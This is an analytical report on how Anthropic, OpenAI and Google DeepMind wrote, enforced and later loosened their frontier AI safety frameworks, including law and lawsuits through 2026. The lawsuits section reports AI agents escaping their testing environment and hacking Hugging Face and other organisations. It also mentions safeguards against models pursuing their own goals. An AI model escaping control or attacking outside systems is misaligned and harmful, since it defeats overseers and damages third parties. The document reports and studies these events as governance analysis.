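### Three ways to change a rule

| | Anthropic (2023) | OpenAI (2023) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
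|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change? | The board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, usually on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The text doesn't say |
| Who can reverse it? | The text doesn't say | The board | The text doesn't say |
| When does the public find out? | Before the change takes effect | The text doesn't say | When the company publishes "substantive revisions as appropriate" |

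The power to amend a framework matters because a company can use it to avoid a strict rule without breaking it. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that scores "high" after mitigation. The deployment rule forbids this, but the chief executive could approve a new definition of "high" under which the model scores "medium". OpenAI could then release the model and still comply with its framework.

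Some of the Beta's rules might have made it harder for OpenAI to change the framework. A team that proposed a change had to set out the evidence for and against it, the board would receive the papers automatically, and employees could see the decision, apart from redactions. But OpenAI also wrote that its leadership could decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and it didn't promise to tell the public before acting on a change.

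Anthropic could have made the same move, but less quietly, because it promised to put any update in the published policy before implementing it. Critics would have a chance to object while the board could still change its mind. The old rule also stayed in force until the new text was published, so the company couldn't excuse a breach by amending the policy afterwards. But Anthropic set no notice period, so it could have published a change in the morning and relied on it that afternoon. It also didn't promise to explain ordinary changes.

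Google DeepMind had less need for an amendment process because its framework contained little that it would have had to amend. The framework also let the company decide which revisions were worth publishing.

### Anthropic's emergency exception

Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly towards catastrophe, if AI itself would be useful in the defence. It would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly "to the extent possible".

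These are demanding conditions, but Anthropic could have loosened its rules without meeting them, because the ordinary process for updating the policy did not limit how far the board could go. Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests, but this did not rule out larger changes. It never wrote that only an emergency would justify a large retreat, though a reader could fairly infer this, since there was otherwise little reason to describe an emergency. Anthropic eventually dropped the pause pledge by issuing a new version of the policy.

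### Could the trust or the boards overrule management?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders. Its main power was to elect some of Anthropic's directors, and in time a majority of them. The 2023 policy also gave it the right to hear about changes to the policy and comment on them, but not to veto them.

Critics doubted that this power was significant. About a year after the policy took effect, they complained that the trust had chosen only one director when it was entitled to choose three of the five, and that none of its remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI. A large enough majority of investors could also change the arrangement, and Anthropic had not disclosed the size required.

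There was also a legal doubt. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, pointed out that directors chosen by the trust still owe duties to the shareholders. They might therefore hesitate to remove a chief executive over a safety rule when that would cost the shareholders a great deal. One reply is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, so a board that weighed both carefully could probably defend such a decision in court. That seems right, but the critics mostly doubted that the directors would act, even if the law allowed it.

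OpenAI's board had more explicit authority. It could reverse a decision by the leadership or order a different one. But OpenAI published the framework less than a month after the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had dismissed him and then taken him back within five days, when most of the staff threatened to leave. A board with that experience would know that it could lose a dispute with management even when it had the formal authority to decide it.

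OpenAI later gave the job to a smaller group. OpenAI (2025) reported that the board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to oversee major model releases. Under the revised framework of April 2025, the committee oversees decisions about safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership still makes the decisions.

### Who would report a breach?

Anthropic gave a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of ensuring that the company carried out its commitments. The officer would report to the board and the trust each quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation", and would report serious failures sooner. This is a useful check on neglect but a weaker one on a deliberate breach, because Anthropic neither gave the officer authority to stop a training run nor said who could dismiss the officer.

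An employee who saw a breach might have had nowhere to report it. Anthropic promised a policy for reporting non-compliance, including anonymously, but only "as part of reaching ASL-3", so the promise did not require one before then.

At OpenAI, the Preparedness team would report monthly to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, though any of the three could change how often. Qualified outsiders "will" audit the scorecard evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods, which could catch a score that someone had pushed down. But the advisory group would set how often audits took place, and the leadership made all final decisions, including those about audits, unless the board overruled it. The leadership also appointed the advisory group's members and chair. So in practice the chief executive had a large say in how closely their own decisions were checked.

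Google DeepMind named no officer, committee or board with a duty to check compliance, and said only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties.

### What the law could do in 2023 and 2024

An ordinary citizen could not sue to enforce a framework as a contract, because the public had given nothing in return for the company's promises. Anthropic did, however, write that its agreements with distribution partners, the companies that resell access to Claude, must bind them to the same or similar safety measures. A partner that ignored those measures could therefore be in breach of contract.

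The more promising route was the law against deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it had long used that power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. California's unfair competition law also covers deceptive practices.

Under such laws, how easily a regulator could challenge a framework depends heavily on its wording. A false statement of fact, such as "we tested this model and it scored medium", is the easiest to challenge. A broken promise is harder, because a promise is not a lie if the company meant it at the time, though leaving it on a website after abandoning it might mislead people. An unmet aim is harder still. The regulator must also show that the statement mattered to the people it misled, and few customers choose a chatbot based on its maker's rules on bioweapons. A clause that lets the company revise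 its policy gives it another defence. No regulator appears to have brought a case over a framework in those two years.

### Did companies keep their other voluntary promises?

The White House commitments of July 2023 offer some evidence on how companies treat promises that nobody enforces. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as having a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored one point for an indicator if its own public documents, published up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it, and zero if not. Two of the researchers scored every case independently, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

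The average was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which Anthropic's containment measures also cover. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes. Only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats.

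A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence except on public reporting, and some have good reasons to keep quiet about security. A high score can also overstate a company's compliance. Some companies met the commitments on watermarking only because they made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undercut it. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspected that the earliest signatories scored well partly because their ordinary business already fitted the commitments.

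The White House text firmly commits companies to vague goals, as in "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic scored on that indicator, but it is hard to say whether either broke a promise. The study's researchers called such vagueness a core source of disagreement between the two scorers, and recommended that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. We can learn much less from the scores about whether a company would stop training a valuable model, since almost everything on the list would cost far less.

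### Laws that require a company to follow its own framework

California changed the law in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, having vetoed a broader bill the year before. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

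| Law | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | No penalty made public |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Not yet in force |

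The original frameworks would have had very different legal force under SB 53. The Attorney General could have sued OpenAI for releasing a model that it had itself scored "high" after mitigation, whereas Google DeepMind would have complied even if its response plan was weak. The law requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations and internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it could reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

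California has not yet decided how much detail it will demand. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, counts this among the design choices that will shape for years how the state manages risk. The report describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check them.

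The law's rules on amendments are weaker than those in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could change a rule, act on the change the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. Requiring a justification does improve on all three original frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to publish changes in advance, the duty to comply should cover that promise too, at least until the company removes it.

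Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. However, the law doesn't say how to count violations, so one episode might produce several. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators also added an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so an honest mistake there is still a violation.

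SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and it bars retaliation. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. An engineer outside those roles who noticed that training had not stopped as the framework required might have to rely on older, more general laws.

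In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it. Signatories commit to write a safety framework, implement it and send each update to the EU's AI Office within days. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the Act itself, so a company that ignored its framework would lose its easiest proof of compliance and need another. The AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), though lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

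New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### The lawsuits of 2026

In the first serious test of SB 53, in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, which for a loss of control means death or bodily injury.

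In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, leading with laws older than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. This argument from deception was available in 2023, but the state applies it to a statement of fact, not a promise to pause. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

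A group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen filed a broader suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case does not appear to rest on the frameworks. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, such as developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and breaking a published safety policy is not among them. The opening of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on recent incidents and on executives' own warnings. It also says that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, a claim that would weaken a case for enforcing their existing plans.

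Litigation may already have contributed to a pause. Florida had sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. The judge had not yet ruled.

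## What became of the three promises as models grew more capable?

All three companies have rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI replaced its two rules on post-mitigation scores in April 2025, and Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. Google DeepMind, which had promised the least, made its text more specific. Several of these changes came shortly before a model would have tested the old wording.

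### Anthropic resets the alarm

Anthropic retained its main promise in version 2.0 of its policy, published in October 2024, but changed what would trigger it. The promise was still on the first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

In 2023 a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks, such as writing a simple worm, would have triggered a pause unless the ASL-3 security was ready. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not have to pause. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold changed because Anthropic no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, called for ASL-3. That may well be right, since some of the tasks were easy. But the change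 also removed the only trigger that two outsiders reading the same transcripts could have agreed on.

Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Instead, its staff would make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous capability. The company said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer because the science could not support a precise figure, and raised the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six.

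Version 2 kept the pause but added a step before it. If the required safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to implement. If the security standard was still unmet, training of a comparable or stronger model had to stop.

Anthropic also reported on its own compliance that month. On its policy page, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the 2023 text:

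- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
- In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

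Anthropic judged that none of these made its models noticeably less safe. The second is the most relevant to the wording, because the duty to publish a revised policy was the main check on a company that wanted to replace an inconvenient test with a milder one. In this case, no pause depended on the swap. Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

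### The ASL-4 deadline

Anthropic promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, it said it would no longer maintain this commitment. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

Less than two months later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, and the dispute over ASL-4 began. Version 2.1 gives some support to Hubinger's reply that the policy already specified the next thresholds. In that version, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It had also split its threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically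 accelerating progress.

So Anthropic had mostly kept its 2023 promise if the promise covered only capabilities, but not if it also covered safeguards. Either way, the company did not break the rule in force on the day of the release, because it had withdrawn the old rule 52 days earlier.

### ASL-3 security, minus the insiders

Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else as well.

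Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that it hardly affected the risk. Its concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is reasonable for that one threat, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2023 standard, which was supposed to make theft unlikely by any attacker other than a state. On a plain reading, that includes a skilled employee who steals the weights for money.

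The timing looks bad, since Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it. But the company was strict about when ASL-3 applied, adopting it for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed it, before establishing that it did. The release was also the closest the 2023 design came to working as its defenders had hoped, because the safeguards were ready when the model was and nobody had to pause.

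### The pledge goes

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the next threshold, the lower one for AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If a model had reached the threshold, the policy would have required an affirmative case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, whereas in 2023 such a case had been only part of a "possible sketch".

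Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's stated reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer, so a company that stopped alone might leave AI development to less careful ones.

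The later texts of version 3 keep the same structure. Set beside the 2023 policy, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, reads like this:

| Subject | 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | Anthropic will delay in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| The strictest safeguards | Required before training or deployment | Recommended to the industry; "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
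| Pausing in other cases | Not left open, since the rules already required it | "we would strongly consider pausing" |
| Competitors' models | No excuse for moving a model down a level | Part of the test for whether Anthropic must delay |

Anthropic now separates its own safeguard plans from its recommendations for everyone. The plans include a firm promise to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. The recommendations are more demanding. For example, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate research. SL4 is the fourth of five levels on a scale for protecting model weights. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals that are "not hard commitments".

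Other promises became firmer. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the risks of its models are justified. About once a year it will pay an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Staff can now report breaches anonymously. If the company decides to go ahead mainly because competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outsider can check much of this, but a company could do all of it and still train a model whose safeguards it considered too weak, as long as it explained its decision.

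### When Anthropic would still have to delay

The appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause pledge. It uses "highly capable" for models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and describes three scenarios.

In one case, Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

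In another scenario, Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their efforts, and delay until it can.

The third applies when one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic then promises a "significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

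"Will delay" is as firm as anything in the 2023 text, but it applies only under certain conditions. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of one another and one competitor is careless, which is roughly what people usually mean by an AI race. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither of the first two scenarios applies and the appendix requires no delay.

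Another change is that doubt, which kept training paused in 2023, now weighs against a delay. Under the appendix, Anthropic must delay only once it has good evidence about other companies, and it warns that it will often lack enough information about them.

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether the list was exhaustive. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This addressed the fear that the policy forbade extra caution, but it added no new obligation.

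Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but wrote that it "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". Anthropic would presumably answer that it had always said the policy might change, and that the situation it was preparing for, in which one company stopped while others continued, had "not yet arisen". Both descriptions fit the facts. Anthropic did not breach the rules of version 2.2 by replacing them, but anyone who took a job there or supported the company believing it would stop has still lost what they were promised.

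### November 2026: a threshold passes

The threshold in the appendix soon mattered. Under Version 3.4, it is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

The second test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

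Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase. A year at double speed therefore brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic had made the test harder to meet in July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had required only that the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration, with no comparison to the fastest past progress. The company explained that it did not want to count cases where AI was merely keeping a slowing field at its old pace.

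Anthropic met the harder test within about four months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The last two statements are compatible because the determination was about a trend rather than that particular model.

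METR, an outside evaluator, had come close to the same view about an earlier date. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the unredacted report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which leaves the public with little to judge by.

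### What the policy required then

Version 3.4 does not require a pause when the threshold is met. It sets out what Anthropic plans to do around that point:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including threats from insiders and from AI systems
- assess its models systematically for dangerous goals
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them
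- publish its progress in Risk Reports, subject to outside review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, nearly three months early.

Anthropic must obtain outside review once a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". In November, Anthropic said the threshold had been met but did not name a model that had crossed it. On a literal reading, the duty may not start until such a model exists. METR had reviewed the August report anyway.

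The appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its duties could begin sooner, though they would still depend on the competition. Dario Amodei wrote later in November that the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had clear evidence of a significant lead. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

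Whether the 2023 policy would have required more is partly a guess, because it had no threshold for accelerated research. A test result would have started a pause, but an expectation about future models would not, because Anthropic had exempted its forecasts. The Claude models of late 2026 would almost certainly have passed the old autonomy tasks, but a model that passed them needed only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had adopted in 2025. The outcome would then have depended on how Anthropic defined ASL-4. If the definition had included dramatic acceleration of research, a model that reached that threshold in testing would have had to wait for ASL-4 security, however long that took.

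Version 2.2 allows a less speculative comparison because it had a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress and required safeguards for them. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy such models without those safeguards. If a model had reached that threshold, the company would have needed to have the safeguards in place, use an interim equivalent, or halt. The older rules could therefore force a pause, but only after a model had shown the ability. The 2026 rule takes expectations into account but does not require a pause.

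Anthropic may amend the policy again. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing of 2 November, the company was considering a revision to keep humans in control of frontier model development. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### A delay nobody had promised

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, added that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees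 from building models to safety and security work.

Reports differed on what had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz described a delay in training and mentioned paused launches separately. People had found the same ambiguity in "and/or" three years earlier.

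The delay resembles in substance the old containment rule, which made training wait for security. But no clause of version 3.4 required the delay, and Amodei said it was a precaution, not a response to a security incident. Anthropic chose when the delay started and will decide when it ends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had objected to an earlier round of slowdowns for the same reason, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

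The six-week delay may also slow progress less than it sounds. Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would carry on. Lifland thought the model behind this estimate gave a figure that was somewhat too low. Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland thought this could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up as AI took over more of the research.

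Amodei's language has changed considerably since 2023, when he promised governments that training would wait for safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he is writing about AI development in general, not one model. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This is still a promise of a kind, but only Anthropic can tell whether its condition has been met.

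### OpenAI replaces the second score

OpenAI's rules drew a complaint about openness before the company had a dangerous model to apply them to. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it announced that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any category but did not publish the scorecard, and Stein-Perlman criticized it for that. OpenAI published the scorecard that August, with "medium" for persuasion and "low" for everything else. If the scores were right, OpenAI had kept its deployment rule, though for three months outsiders had to rely on its announcement.

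None of the models OpenAI released under the Beta had a published overall rating above "medium", so the deployment rule never visibly held one back. But in February 2025, OpenAI warned in the safety documentation for its research agent, Deep Research, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have raised their rating to "high".

In April OpenAI replaced the framework. It dropped the "medium" ceiling on post-mitigation scores and now requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. OpenAI now rates only what a model can do, and judges the safeguards separately.

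The advantage of this is that OpenAI no longer has to describe a dangerous model as "medium" because it refuses requests, and staff can no longer pass by adjusting a model until it scores just under the threshold. But the "medium" threshold at least had a published definition, whereas OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group, now decides what "sufficiently" means.

The development rule changed less. Models with Critical capability need adequate safeguards during training. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and wrote that it would halt further development until it had. On paper, that is at least as strict as the Beta. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, so a model that was too persuasive, the first of its two 2023 scenarios, could no longer trigger either rule.

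OpenAI's April text introduced a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that this did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause lets a competitor's conduct loosen an existing duty, whereas in Anthropic's appendix, when a duty to delay begins depends on competitors.

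In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first model OpenAI treated as High, for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and released it with extra safeguards. The Beta would have allowed the release if the safeguards had brought the model back down to "medium", but nobody calculated the model's score with safeguards.

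A sharper dispute followed in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving. It accused OpenAI of omitting them and so breaking California's new law. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it did not think this one did. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. A company may be sincere when it interprets its own unclear wording in its favour, but readers cannot treat that wording as a firm promise until someone else has the power to interpret it.

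### Google DeepMind fills in some of the blanks

Google DeepMind had little to withdraw. The second version of its framework, from February 2025, added part of what critics had found lacking in the first. It recommended a level of security for each CCL, with the highest for models that could automate AI research. Under this version, once a model reached a CCL for misuse, the company would make it generally available only after an internal governance body had approved a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

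"Only after" is firm wording, and it now applied to named capabilities. The security levels were recommendations that the company could revise. The company also added the broadest competitor clause of the three, under which its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations across the field adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it set no conditions on using the clause.

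In version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that speed up AI research, which narrowed the gap over internal use. It also added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Version 3.1 followed in 2026.

Google DeepMind kept the response plan through these revisions and has used it. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company disclosed that the model had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It judged that the model had not reached the CCL itself but that a successor might within months, and wrote that it was putting its response plan in place and had sped up work on mitigations. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and the company released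 it with additional safeguards.

By its own account, Google DeepMind did what it had said it would do. It formed a plan, tested more and strengthened its mitigations, and it did not report pausing any work. The 2024 text allowed work to continue as long as the model had not reached the CCL. Since the plan is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether it was demanding. Still, Google DeepMind publicly disclosed that the early warning had been triggered, which it had never promised to do.

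The main accusation of a breach concerned the pledge Google had signed in Seoul rather than its Frontier Safety Framework of 2024. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model some three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the pledge, which included commitments on transparency. Google answered that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. It had described the March version as experimental. The parliamentarians could not easily have brought the same complaint under the framework, in which Google did not promise to publish such information.

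### The promises and their outcomes

| Original promise | Later wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay if clearly in the lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards (February 2026) | Dropped; no pause under it ever became public |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before training past the ASL-3 alarm | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded (March 2025) | Changed 52 days before the first ASL-3 release |
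| Anthropic: meet the ASL-3 security standard | The same standard, without protection against sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Applied in a narrower form |
| OpenAI: deploy only models at "medium" or below after mitigation | High-capability models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk (April 2025) | Changed three months before the first model treated as High |
| OpenAI: develop further only models at "high" or below after mitigation | Halt at Critical capability until safeguards for it exist (April 2025) | Reworded, about as strict; never visibly triggered under the Beta |
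| Google DeepMind: form a response plan after an early warning | Still a response plan (2025) | Kept, by the company's account; plan not published |
| Google DeepMind: apply "appropriate" mitigations | Recommended security levels, and release only after an approved safety case (2025) | Made more specific, but may depend on what competitors do |

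## Should a developer make firm promises about risks it cannot yet measure?

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge before any model had clearly triggered it, and several of its reasons for doing so would also have been reasons not to make the pledge in 2023. Almost everyone in the debate that followed accepts that the thresholds in the first frameworks were guesses. They disagree about whether a company should make a binding promise based on a guess, and about what it owes the people who believed the promise.

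### Promising before anyone can measure

Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, defended firm promises in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), written in October 2023 when campaigners were calling for a pause in AI development. He replied that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it. A scaling policy puts that condition in writing. The developer stops when a model shows a certain capability and resumes after meeting certain safety targets.

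Hubinger also gave a reason to promise early. Companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, and the strictest conditions apply only to future models, so a promise is easiest to get while the danger is too distant to measure.

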